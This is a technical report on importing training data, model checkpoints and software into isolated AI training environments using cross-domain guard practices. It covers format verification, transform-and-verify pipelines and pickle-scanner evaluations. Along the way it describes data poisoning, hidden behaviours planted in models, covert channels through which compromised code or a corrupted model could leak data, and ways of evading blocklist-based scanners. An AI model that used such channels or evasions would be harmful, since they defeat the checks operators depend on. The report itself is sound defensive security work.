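# Using cross-domain guard practices to import AI training data, models and code

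## What guards do and what an AI training environment imports

A cross-domain guard is a device or system that sits between two computer networks with different levels of trust and passes only data that meets a set policy. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use guards to exchange data between secret and less secret networks, and operators of critical infrastructure use them to shield control systems. AI developers now have a similar problem. A cluster of computers that trains an AI model may need to stay cut off from outside networks to protect the model from theft and sabotage, but it still has to import training data, existing models and a great deal of software made elsewhere.

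A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy and level of trust. In *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), the Australian Cyber Security Centre counts even the internet as a domain, one with no defined policy and unbounded risk. An organisation's office network and its secret network are two domains. The secret networks of two different organisations are also separate domains, as the Centre points out in a shorter guide. Where two domains meet, engineers call the more trusted one the high side and the less trusted one the low side. An import, or low-to-high transfer, moves data from the low side to the high side, and an export moves it the other way. A flow is one defined kind of transfer, with a fixed source, destination, data type and set of checks. A single guard may carry many flows. An isolated training environment is a high side consisting of a cluster for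 training or running AI models, with no ordinary connection to outside networks.

Practitioners also use a wider term, cross domain solution. *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, from the US National Security Agency (NSA), defines these solutions as controlled interfaces through which people or programs can access or transfer information between domains. Many people call the whole solution a "guard", and this section does too, though the Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that a product sold as a guard may lack parts of a complete solution. The Centre's guidance associates guards mainly with data leaving a network, where the concern is that secrets will leak, whereas the concern with imports is what the data will do once it arrives.

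### One message through a guard

Suppose a weather service on an unclassified network sends observations to a planning system on a secret network. Each message is about sixty characters long and has six fields: message type, station code, time, temperature, wind direction and wind speed.

The weather service opens a network connection to the low-side half of the guard. The guard blocks everything by default, so it first checks that the connection comes from the weather service's own server and has the right credentials for this flow. The connection ends at the low-side half, and none of the sender's network packets continue toward the secret network. An attack that depends on malformed packets can therefore reach only the low-side half.

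The guard now holds sixty characters of text and inspects them. Tenable's *Security Policy Filters* reproduces an older wording of US government guidance that lists the usual tests: maximum file lengths, maximum field sizes, data types, particular words, listed values and ranges of values. For the weather flow, the guard checks that there are exactly six fields and that the station code is on a list of 500 known stations. It requires a time, to the minute, within the past hour, a whole-number temperature between −90 and 60 degrees, a wind direction from 0 to 359 and a wind speed from 0 to 250 knots. If any test fails, the guard blocks the message.

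When a message passes, the guard reads its six values into an internal record and writes a new message from that record to replace the original. The new message leaves out stray spaces, odd character encodings and anything else an attacker hid between the fields. It goes through a data diode, which is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, to the high-side half of the guard. That half opens a new connection to the planning system and delivers the message. The guard logs each decision. If one of its filters crashes, the flow stops, because the designers prefer losing a weather report to letting an unchecked one through.

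An attacker who has completely taken over the weather service can get only about 409 billion different messages through. The message type is fixed, and the other five fields allow 500 stations, 60 times, 151 temperatures, 360 directions and 251 speeds. The total is less than 2 to the power 39, so each message can carry fewer than 39 bits of the attacker's data, or about five characters of text. A tester can also try all 1,322 legal field values and check that the planning system handles each one properly.

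The guard cannot check whether the temperature is true. An attacker can report frost in the Sahara in July and the message will pass. The Australian Cyber Security Centre distinguishes the format that conveys information from the information itself, and asks that a security policy consider both. In this example, the guard controls the format almost completely but only checks that the content is within range. The planners can accept this because they can compare a station's reports with those of its neighbours.

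Guards often carry data that is less structured than fixed-format messages. The same guidance also lists business files and even bulk operational data bound for a classified network among their uses, so large imports have precedent. But it warns that confidence in the checking falls as the data gets more complex, and it treats a short list of allowed data types as an important part of any design. For complicated documents, it recommends taking the file apart, dropping whatever does not fit the specification and rebuilding a clean copy. Even then, it says, there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data.

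### The four practices

The NSA office that sets US requirements for cross domain solutions keeps its library of standards on Intelink, a restricted government network. Outsiders can read a more general list in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the US standards institute's catalogue of security measures, under entry AC-4, "information flow enforcement". Open Security Architecture reproduces the entry in *AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement*, with its 30 current enhancements, which are numbered additions to the basic requirement. NIST comments in the entry that most of the enhancements address cross-domain needs and that ordinary commercial products generally lack such capabilities. Four practices from this tradition matter for AI imports, and the weather message example included all of them.

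Format verification checks every part of a file against an exact specification and rejects the file if any part doesn't conform. The strictest version, enhancement AC-4(14), calls for filters "requiring fully enumerated formats that restrict data structure and content".

Allowlisting admits only listed items, formats, sources or signers. AC-4 covers it across several enhancements, including the check on data type identifiers in AC-4(12) and the authentication of source and destination in AC-4(17). The list of 500 stations was a small allowlist of values.

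A protocol break ends the sender's network connection at the boundary and carries only the payload onward over a new connection. No AC-4 enhancement has that name, but AC-4(7) requires one-way flow in hardware, and a data diode normally needs a protocol break to work.

Per-flow accreditation is formal approval of each flow by the official who accepts its risk. AC-4(20) calls for approved solutions in approved configurations, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that accepting the risk of one use does not automatically apply to another.

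An official who approved the weather messages has not approved radar images from the same weather service, because an image format is a different data type that can go wrong in different ways.

### What a training environment imports

Training data is the largest import by volume. A text dataset is a collection of documents, mostly web pages, books and program code. Training software splits these documents into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A multimedia dataset adds images, sound or video, usually with captions. A checkpoint is one or more files that store a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and sometimes its training state. Teams import checkpoints to start from an existing model or to run one.

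The other imports are software. A package is a bundle of code that other programs use, and one package commonly requires dozens more. A compiled kernel is a machine-code routine that runs on an AI accelerator, the specialised chip that does the arithmetic of training. A container image is a packaged file system that holds a program and everything it needs to run, so it often includes packages and compiled kernels.

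The sizes in the table are rough estimates, not measurements of particular products. The data and checkpoint sizes are calculated by multiplication, using the assumptions in the last column. Large text collections now exceed ten trillion tokens, and the largest openly released models have reached a trillion parameters (a parameter is one weight). The software sizes are rules of thumb.

| Import | Typical size | Basis of the estimate |
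|---|---|---|
| Text dataset | 60 terabytes | 15 trillion tokens at about 4 bytes each, uncompressed |
| Image dataset | 100 terabytes | 1 billion images at 100 kilobytes each |
| Video dataset | 2.25 petabytes (2,250 terabytes) | 1 million hours at 5 megabits per second |
| Checkpoint, weights only | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1 trillion parameters at 1 or 2 bytes each |
| Checkpoint with training state | 14 terabytes | 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes, plus 12 bytes each for a precise copy and two running averages |
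| Package | Under 1 megabyte to several gigabytes | A small utility at one end, a training framework with its accelerator libraries at the other |
| Compiled kernel | Tens of kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes | A single routine, or a library with many variants for different chips |
| Container image | 10 to 20 gigabytes | Operating system files, a training framework and accelerator libraries |

Sixty terabytes is the volume of a trillion weather messages. An operator can ease the volume problem by buying more guards and faster links, but the lack of structure is harder to deal with. An attacker who writes a 4,000-character web page using only the 95 printable characters of plain English text can choose about 26,000 bits, nearly 700 times as many as in the weather message, and a collection of 15 trillion tokens has room for about 15 billion such pages. No specification lists the legal values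 of a paragraph, so a guard can confirm that the page is text and is not too long, but it has no further rules of the kind that made the weather flow safe.

Checkpoints can have a very simple structure, since most of the file is a long run of numbers. A guard could check that each number is in range, but that check wouldn't show what the model will do. Packages, kernels and container images are manageable in size, but they are meant to run on the high side, so a guard that blocked everything executable would block all of them.

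### Four harms an import can do

Guard builders have long sorted threats by target. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's first group covers outsiders who pass malicious content upward to damage the high side, or pass software upward to leak data back down. Its second group covers attacks on the guard itself. For AI imports, it helps to sort threats by what the imported item does, because each practice works well against some harms and poorly against others.

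An import can exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. For example, an image file's header might declare a picture far smaller than the data that follows. A decoder that doesn't check for the mismatch sets aside memory for the small picture, copies in the large one and overwrites adjacent memory, which a skilled attacker can use to take control of the machine. The attack requires a flaw in the reading program, but a guard that opens files to inspect them has flaws too, so the attack can happen before the file gets past the guard.

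An import can run its own code without exploiting a flaw. When somebody installs a package or starts a container, the code inside runs with whatever privileges that user has. Some checkpoints carry the same risk because they use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can run code when a program loads the file.

An import can corrupt a model's behaviour, mainly through poisoning, in which an attacker plants training data that gives the model a fault or a hidden behaviour of the attacker's choosing. This can happen even when every file conforms to its specification and every program runs as its developers intended. The closest equivalent in the traditional use of guards is the false temperature, but the planners who received it could look at it and doubt it. A poisoned page is hard to spot among billions of others, and its effect appears, if at all, in a model that someone uses months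 later for another purpose. An imported checkpoint can also already contain the fault.

The last harm is that an import can help open a path for data to leave. A diode on the import side stops any reply along the same line, but an isolated environment nearly always has some other way out. Staff export results, technicians remove disks, and the finished model may go to users elsewhere. Malicious code on the high side can hide stolen data in one of those legitimate exports, and a corrupted model might do something similar through its answers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that, with complex data types, a guard can narrow such hidden channels but is unlikely to close them entirely.

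This fourth harm is worth listing separately because an operator can fight it at the outward boundary, by tightly limiting what leaves, even after every check on the way in has failed. One could still argue that it is only a consequence of the other three, since it usually depends on one of them having happened first.

### Who faces the problem now

In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks, in cloud systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, the department requires Level 6 for classified data in the cloud and reserves Level 7 for top secret and other especially sensitive information. It was unclear at the time whether all eight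 companies were already authorised to operate at those levels.

Deployments have progressed since then. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said in September that the department would extend frontier models (the most capable ones) to its secret and top secret networks and into special access programmes (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). To serve the same customers, CoreWeave, a cloud company, and Leidos, a defence contractor, plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside accredited secure data centres (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

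These networks will also have to import models repeatedly. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its Claude models, the Pentagon began replacing them on its classified systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that about 90 per cent of the move was complete by early September. Emil Michael, the official in charge, concluded that the department should have several models available because the leading one changes every month or even every week. For each replacement that runs inside a classified network, another checkpoint and more software to run it must cross the guarded boundary.

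So far this mostly concerns running models that someone else trained, but the Pentagon has also discussed training on the high side. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a US defence official, that the department planned secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of a company's model, and the department would keep ownership of the data. Before using classified data, the department would test how well models performed with unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery. If this goes ahead as described, the data centre will need to import at least a commercial checkpoint and a training framework, and quite possibly a large set of images.

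The plan also shows that a trained model can leak information. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* cites a concern from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, that if the whole department shared one such model, people could learn things from it that they aren't cleared to know. This could happen without an attacker, but a poisoned import that made the model reveal more would make it worse.

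AI companies are the other group, and for them isolation is still mostly a proposal. The most detailed public version is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (version 0.1) that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published in March. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It means security that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. The draft describes such an operation as roughly 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a state's infrastructure and a budget of up to $1 billion.

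Its main intended customer is an AI company close to automating its own research. The aim is to protect that company's models from theft, but the list of assets also includes the inputs to AI systems, because an attacker could use them to poison a model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. This first version also counts misaligned or compromised AI models as a kind of insider threat, but has no measures specific to them.

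The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, produced the draft. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports more than 50 participants, while the draft describes a technical track of 100 people from AI companies, government security and data centre operators. The acknowledgements name serving security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The draft notes that being named does not imply agreement with everything in it, so it should not be read as a commitment by those companies.

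The draft is also not binding. Its stated aim is to give AI companies the option of reaching this level by 2028 or 2029, and of switching it on within six months of deciding to. For that reason it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and leaves most other controls to later versions. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning a set of additions to controls that many organisations already use. One of those controls is AC-4, which guard builders know well. The draft proposes a reading of AC-4 for training data, in which outside data waits in a separate staging area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that the best screening now available for harmful content would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

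## Checking the format of bulk training data

Format verification works only if the specification covers every borderline case, the checker always either accepts or rejects the file, and the training software that reads the file on the high side follows the same specification. If the checker and the training software interpret a file differently, the software will load something other than what the guard approved.

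Suppose a file begins with a table of three record lengths (10, 20 and 30 bytes), followed by 60 bytes of text. A syntax check confirms that each length is a whole number written in four bytes. A second check, on relations between fields, confirms that the lengths add up to 60. If an attacker changes the last length to 3,000, the file still passes the syntax check, but a program that skips the second check will read 3,000 bytes from memory for a record that has only 30. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that exposed the memory of many of the world's secure web servers, worked this way. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) traces it to two length fields that the software never compared, so the inner length could be 65,535 when the whole message was four bytes long.

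Semantic verification checks whether the values make sense to the application that will receive them. Becrypt (2026), which sells a guard for messages in the text format XML, uses a hardware module to check that each message is well-formed XML and leaves the meaning to a later stage. Relations between fields can be checked as part of either the format or the meaning, and sometimes nobody checks them. Bratus, in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, written for the US defence research agency DARPA, warns against leaving these checks to the application, because by then the data is already influencing its behaviour.

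Malware scanning is a separate technique from format verification, and mostly looks for signs of known attacks. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), lists antivirus scans apart from checks on format, type and range. A format verifier can reject a new attack if the attack breaks the specification. But it will pass a valid text file containing the full text of a known virus, which does nothing until someone runs it. Collections of program code contain many such samples, so a scanner may discard useful training data that a format verifier would keep.

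### Why only simple formats allow a complete check

Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began a line of research called language-theoretic security in 2009. Researchers in this field treat the set of valid inputs as a formal language, in the mathematical sense, and study how powerful a machine must be to recognise it.

Regular languages need the simplest checker, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the input in a single pass. The weather message from the previous section is regular. So is a file of a billion records that all follow one rigid layout, because the checker can judge each record without looking at the others. Bratus and colleagues argue that code that reads one such record safely will read any number of them safely.

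Nested formats need a more powerful checker. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, lists can contain other lists to any depth. A machine with a fixed number of states can only track nesting to a limited depth, so an attacker only has to nest one level deeper than the checker's author allowed for. Adding a stack, a record of the open lists that can grow as needed, solves this. The languages that such a machine can check are called context-free.

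Length fields make a format harder to check because the validity of one part of the file depends on a number stored elsewhere. If objects nest and each has its own length, all the lengths have to agree. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of fields, reaching about half a million for 1,000 fields. A program can do them all in principle, but programmers forget some, and attackers look for those gaps first. For the most complex formats, including those that amount to programs, no checker can always give the right answer, and more testing doesn't change that. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) compares this to the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no general method can answer. It advises designers to keep formats regular, or at most context-free without length fields.

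There is some evidence that complexity causes flaws, but it is crude. In 2017 Bratus and colleagues counted 850 published vulnerabilities related to XML and 96 related to JSON. An XML document can make the program reading it fetch other documents or expand abbreviations before anyone has validated it, and one known attack expands a short document to gigabytes. JSON has no such features. But XML is also older, with more years of software in which to find flaws, so we can't tell from the counts whether complexity or age explains the difference.

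DARPA's guidance gives builders rules based on this theory. Bratus wants a machine-readable model of each format that describes it down to the individual bits and includes every relation between fields. Tools should then generate the checking code from the model, since he considers hand-written parsers (programs that read a format) unfit for high-assurance systems. Metadata should be modelled and checked like everything else, because some program will eventually display it or act on it. In a dataset, metadata includes captions, web addresses and file names.

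Generating code from a formal description of the format is not enough on its own. Tools could already do this with ASN.1, a much older standard for describing messages formally, yet Bratus and colleagues found 95 vulnerability entries connected with it. They blame its complicated encoding rules and the tools themselves, so the format has to be simplified before code is generated from it.

Bratus also rejects "input sanitization", in which a filter looks for dangerous sequences and edits them out. Internet Explorer 8 used such a filter against malicious scripts, and its edits made some safe web pages vulnerable. A script that strips suspicious strings from web pages may improve a dataset, but it should not count as a boundary defence.

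### Transform and verify

Most training data comes in complicated formats, and no AI company can persuade the rest of the web to use simple ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed the same difficulty in its pattern for safely importing data, which converts complex data to a simple form outside the boundary and then checks the simple form. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's guide to its own products, lists the NCSC principles involved and shows one way of building to them:

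1. A server on the low side ends the sender's connection and tries to parse the file as each of the types the operator allows. If none fits, the file goes no further.
2. The server extracts the useful information and writes it into a simple structure. It does the same for anything embedded in the file, such as a picture in a document, and drops whatever it can't extract.
3. The simple structure travels over a one-way path to the verifier, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). This is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a single job.
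4. The FPGA checks the structure against its specification and drops the stream if it finds an error.
5. A second server, on the high side, builds a new file from the verified structure and delivers it over a new connection.

The principles also call for a check, in hardware or software, that the data is valid for the application receiving it. SISL, a simple text format designed for the NCSC pattern, shows why this is necessary. A count of three in SISL is `count: !int "3"`, but the grammar would also accept `count: !int "banana"` because it requires only a type name followed by quoted characters. *pysisl*, a small software library on PyPI that implements SISL, can catch the mistake afterwards by comparing the data with a schema, which lists the fields and the kind of value each should have.

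The verifier is built in hardware because circuits that run no software have no software flaws for an attacker to exploit. The circuits can still contain design mistakes, and somebody has to be able to update them. Everfox's first verifier required physical access for an update. The second has a cryptographically protected management interface, which is more convenient but gives an attacker another target.

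Vendors call the process content disarm and reconstruction when they apply it to documents and media. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* explains that hardware alone has trouble with complex data structures, so software transforms the data and an FPGA verifies the result. On another page, Glasswall quotes the NSA's cross-domain office as saying that government and commercial tests have shown the technique to be "highly effective at stopping malicious attacks". Glasswall is a vendor and chose the quotation, which includes no failure rate.

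Transform and verify conflicts somewhat with the theory behind it. Bratus and colleagues warn programmers never to transform input before validating it, because an attacker can exploit the transformation. The pattern is defensible because the transformation happens on a machine whose loss the operator can tolerate, and the verifier then checks the output as it arrives, with no further changes.

The NCSC is now replacing the pattern. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that six new design principles came out in May and that the NCSC no longer recommends the old ones for new end-to-end architectures. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that new patterns will gradually replace the original import pattern too, and that the new guidance treats a transfer as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in the data.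 NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) assumes an attacker who can develop or obtain attacks on unknown flaws and chain several together. The case for verifying a simple form still holds, but an operator who starts building today shouldn't treat the old diagram as current policy.

Training software needs only a document's text, so the operator of an AI training cluster can skip rebuilding the original file on the high side. An office can't skip this step, because a worker who imports a PDF wants a PDF at the other end. Training can also tolerate rejected documents. If the converter fails on one document in a hundred, the missing document could be a contract that someone in an office needs. A training dataset would shrink by one per cent, which is usually harmless unless the failures cluster in one language or subject.

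### What each dataset format could become

Plain text is almost simple enough for a guard to check as it is. UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one to four bytes for each character, and the first byte determines how many follow, so a machine with a fixed number of states can check it. The operator can also allow only listed characters, which stops tricks such as invisible marks that make text display in a different order from the stored one. But banning all invisible characters would damage Persian text, which uses one to keep certain letters from joining. Extracting text from web pages and PDFs loses more, because it discards layout, often breaks tables and can garble equations. That loss is acceptable when training a general language model, but a dataset of mathematics papers may need a better converter.

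JSON Lines files hold one JSON record per line, such as a page's text with its web address and date. Nesting is one problem with JSON, and repeated field names are another. If a record contains two fields called "text", one program may keep the first and another the last, so a filter could inspect one text while the training software loads the other. The simple form is a fixed list of fields in a fixed order, each ending in a reserved character and none containing further fields. The conversion drops every field that isn't on the list. The list should include the web address and date because researchers use them to remove duplicates and balance sources, even though training on the text doesn't require them.

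Parquet is a compressed table format that stores each column separately. A directory at the end of the file gives the position, size and compression method of every piece, and software reading the file uses it to jump from piece to piece. A checker therefore has to verify many relations between parts of the file. In April 2025 the Apache Parquet project disclosed a flaw in its Java software, CVE-2025-30065, that could let an attacker run code when the software merely parsed the description of a malicious file's columns. The simple form is a plain sequence of rows. It lacks Parquet's compression, which makes the transfer larger, and its quick access to single columns. Training loses nothing, because the high side can write its own Parquet files from the verified rows.

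For an image, the simple form is a bitmap of fixed size, with three bytes for each pixel and no header. The conversion discards camera details, colour profiles, transparency and any resolution above the chosen size. Many training pipelines shrink images to a standard size anyway, so this loss usually doesn't matter, though it might for a model meant to read fine print or satellite pictures. Size is the bigger problem. A billion images that take up 100 terabytes compressed would take up about 790 terabytes as bitmaps of 512 by 512 pixels. The high side can compress them again for storage, but the full volume still has to pass through the verifier. Leaving the images compressed would mean relying on decoders such as libpng, the standard library for PNG images. In November 2025 its maintainers fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-65018, in which certain images made the library write past the end of its memory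 buffer.

DARPA's *Safe Documents* programme suggests a middle way, which is to define a simpler subset of an existing format that keeps its essential functions and write a verified parser for that subset. For images, this might be one kind of JPEG with fixed settings. The parser would be more complicated than a bitmap checker, but the files would stay small.

Video is the hardest format to check. A video file contains nested boxes, each with its own length, and most of its frames record only changes from other frames, so a decoder can't check those frames in isolation. Converting a million hours of ordinary high-definition video to full bitmaps increases its size from 2.25 petabytes to about 670 petabytes. Reducing the video to two frames per second and 256 by 256 pixels brings the bitmaps down to 1.4 petabytes, less than the original. That may be enough for a model that recognises events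 in a scene, but a model that generates smooth video needs the discarded data. Developers of such models will probably have to accept either a complex decoder on the high side or a restricted video format that nobody has yet verified.

An archive only wraps other files, so the converter removes it. The converter unpacks the archive outside, treats each file according to its own type, and limits depth and total size. Without a size limit, a small archive could fill the disk, since one well-known 42-kilobyte archive expands to about 4.5 petabytes. The conversion loses folders, links and permissions, which training doesn't need. Training does need each caption matched to its image, and image datasets often record this only through matching file names, so the converter should write each pair into a single record. Unpacking is itself risky. In June 2025 Python's developers fixed CVE-2025-4517,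 a flaw in Python's tar module that let a crafted archive write files outside the folder where the user unpacked it, even with the setting meant to prevent this.

### A web text dataset as token numbers

Before a language model trains on text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model trains on these numbers rather than the text, so an operator can run the tokenizer outside the boundary and import only the numbers.

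The dataset from the previous section has 15 trillion tokens, and this example assumes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, numbered from 0 to 199,999. The converter downloads web pages, extracts the text, tokenizes it and writes records of exactly 8,192 numbers at four bytes each, padding the last record. The verifier checks that each record is 32,768 bytes long and that every number is below 200,000. The converted dataset has about 1.8 billion records and takes up 60 terabytes, the same as the original text.

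The second rule prevents a memory error. A model uses each token number to look up a row in a table. If the number is beyond the end of the table, a program that doesn't check it could read memory outside the table.

Such a verifier is easy to test and fast to run. A four-byte number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a circuit that checks one value per tick of a 100-megahertz clock can be tested on all of them in 43 seconds. It can check the whole 60-terabyte dataset in about 42 hours. In *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, Cliche, Brock and colleagues describe a JSON verifier built by turning the grammar into tables for a machine with a stack and compiling that machine into an FPGA. They cite a speed of 24 megabits per second for its parser, at which one unit would take about 231 days to check the same amount of data. Either check can easily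 be split among many units, but the JSON verifier would need over 130 times as many to finish in the same time.

The conversion nearly eliminates attacks on the program that reads the dataset, because the high side no longer opens web pages, archives or compressed files. It also prevents code in the dataset from running, unless someone turns the numbers back into a program and runs it. Some kinds of training do this with programming exercises, and the verifier offers no protection there. The verifier also doesn't stop data poisoning, because a poisoned page is still poisoned after it is converted into a sequence of valid numbers.

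The verifier also does little to stop hidden messages. The records have no unused fields to hide data in, but an attacker can encode a message in the choice of tokens, up to about 144,000 bits per record. If malicious software is already running on the high side, the attacker can send it instructions in what looks like ordinary text.

Vocabularies also contain control tokens, such as those marking the end of a document or the start of a user's turn in a conversation. Developers normally set the tokenizer so that ordinary text can't produce these tokens, but a faulty converter might emit them. A sensible numbering assigns 0 to the end-of-document marker and puts the other control tokens at the top of the range, above the verifier's limit. The high side can then add those other tokens itself.

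This approach is less flexible, because a new model can't use the old numbers if researchers change the tokenizer. They can import the whole dataset again, or they can decode the old numbers on the high side and tokenize the text again. Decoding is only a table lookup, and with many modern tokenizers it recovers the original text exactly. But it produces 60 terabytes of text written by outsiders, all of which the new tokenizer, a far more complicated program than a range check, has to process. The output may not even be valid text, because a vocabulary that includes single bytes can encode any sequence of bytes. The high side should therefore run a UTF-8 check before passing anything to the new tokenizer.

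Researchers also need to read the text, for example to trace a model's odd answer to its source. Decoded tokens in a plain text viewer are good enough for this, but a decoded page opened in a web browser could become an attack again. Researchers cannot recover what the converter dropped, such as links and layout, so using an improved text extractor means importing the data again from the original pages. The operator therefore has to keep those pages on the low side.

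Checked plain text is probably the better simple form for a cluster where researchers often try new tokenizers. The check is still regular, and the tokenizer is then the only complicated program on the high side that handles outside text. Token numbers suit a long production run whose tokenizer won't change.

### If an attacker takes over the converter

The converter opens hostile files with decoders like the ones that had flaws in 2025. Over billions of files, an operator should expect an attacker to take over a converter eventually. Everfox raises this objection to ordinary content checkers, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the checker may gain free access to the network behind it.

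With transform and verify, the verifier applies the same two rules to every record, whichever machine produced it, so an attacker who hijacks the converter can still send only complete records of legal numbers. The attacker can't send a malformed archive or a program that the high side will start by itself. This protects the high side's software, provided that the verifier is correct and the converter has no other connection to the high side.

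The dataset itself is less safe, because an attacker who uses one web page to take over the converter can rewrite every page that follows. Screening the original pages cannot detect these changes, because they are made afterwards. The operator should therefore screen the content again after verification, in the form that the training software will load.

Resetting the converter limits the damage a hostile file can do. Everfox's product can start a separate process for each file, so one file can't affect the next. For a dataset of 15 billion pages, an operator might instead start a fresh virtual machine for every 10,000 pages. One successful attack would then reach less than a millionth of the dataset. However, an attacker can plant the same hostile page in many batches.

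Comparing the output of two converters also helps, but mainly with tokenizing, where two correct programs should produce identical numbers. Most parsing of hostile input happens during text extraction, where two independently written programs rarely produce exactly the same text.

The remaining option is to make the converter harder to take over. DARPA's programme aimed to produce high-assurance translators into simple formats, and one of its tools, DaeDaLus, generates parsers that are safe from memory errors. Hardware can offer similar protection. Digital Catapult's *Configured Things enables secure cross-domain data exchange, using CHERIoT for configuration management* describes a company that used CHERI, a processor technology that blocks many memory errors, because the equipment in the NCSC's guidance was too expensive for many businesses.

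## Checking model checkpoints

A checkpoint should be easier to check than a web page. It is nearly all numbers, so a converter has little to discard. The difficulty is in the file formats. Many checkpoints use pickle, which can run code when loaded. Safetensors files are simple enough to check almost completely, and several other formats fall in between.

### Why a pickle file is a program

Python's pickle module saves an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. To load the file, Python starts a small interpreter that carries out the instructions one after another. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction. Most do harmless jobs, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list, but six can make Python import or call other code.

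Legitimate checkpoints need some of those six. A tensor is a grid of numbers, such as one layer's weights. When PyTorch, the most popular training framework, saves a tensor with pickle, the file includes an instruction to call PyTorch's function for rebuilding tensors. A malicious file uses the same kind of instruction to call a function that runs operating system commands. Both files follow the pickle specification, so a format verifier would accept both.

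To stop a malicious file, a scanner has to determine what the program will do, and no scanner can do that reliably for every program. In practice, most scanners look for function names that are on a list of dangerous functions. An attacker can evade them by using a dangerous function that isn't on the list. These scanners also raise false alarms, because some listed functions have harmless uses.

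A safe loader uses the opposite kind of list, an allowlist. It replaces Python's ordinary loader and refuses any file that calls a function not on the list. This comes closer to format verification than scanning does, because the loader's developers describe legitimate checkpoints and don't have to predict attacks.

### How well scanners and safe loaders work

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two scanners and two safe loaders on 336 pickle models. Of these, 252 were benign models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and 84 were malicious, some real and some synthetic.

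| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Benign models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner that reads the file without loading it | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches what the file does as it loads | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Safe loader with one fixed list | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Safe loader with a separate list for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

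PickleBall, the authors' own tool, analyses the source code of the library that produced a model. It works out which functions a genuine model from that library could need and permits only those. Building each list of permitted functions took a median of 14 seconds, though the authors first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand.

The 37.7 per cent refusal rate for PyTorch's loader overstates the problem, because all 95 refusals came from four libraries for image recognition, speech and text labelling. The loader accepted every model from the other twelve. Kellas and colleagues also checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that the loader would refuse at least one model in 219 of them (15.4 per cent). A team that imports only large language models would probably see fewer refusals, because the developers of the best-known open models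 now publish safetensors files.

The zeros in the table apply only to the attacks tested. In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that let a crafted file run code even with the weights-only loader switched on. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, although they knew of no such attack.

False alarms matter more than the table suggests because malicious models are rare. Suppose an operator runs ModelScan on 10,000 checkpoints, ten of them malicious. At the rates above it would catch about nine of the ten and flag about 630 harmless ones, so 98 or 99 per cent of its warnings would be wrong. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of the files flagged on Hugging Face are flagged wrongly. Staff who see that many false warnings will start to ignore them.

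Ohayon and colleagues built a machine-learning classifier that counts how often each kind of instruction occurs in a file and learns which mixtures are typical of attacks. They trained and tested it on 727 labelled files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. It reached an F1 score of 90 per cent, compared with 7 to 63 per cent for existing scanners. (F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of malicious files caught.) On the PickleBall dataset, it scored 81 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for PickleBall itself.

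F1 is a poor measure for a guard, however, because it treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. Based on the counts in the table, ModelScan's F1 score on the PickleBall dataset would be about 86 per cent, higher than either, even though it let nine malicious models through. PickleBall missed none and lost points only for refusing benign models. An operator who can ask for a refused model in another format should prefer PickleBall's false alarms to missed attacks.

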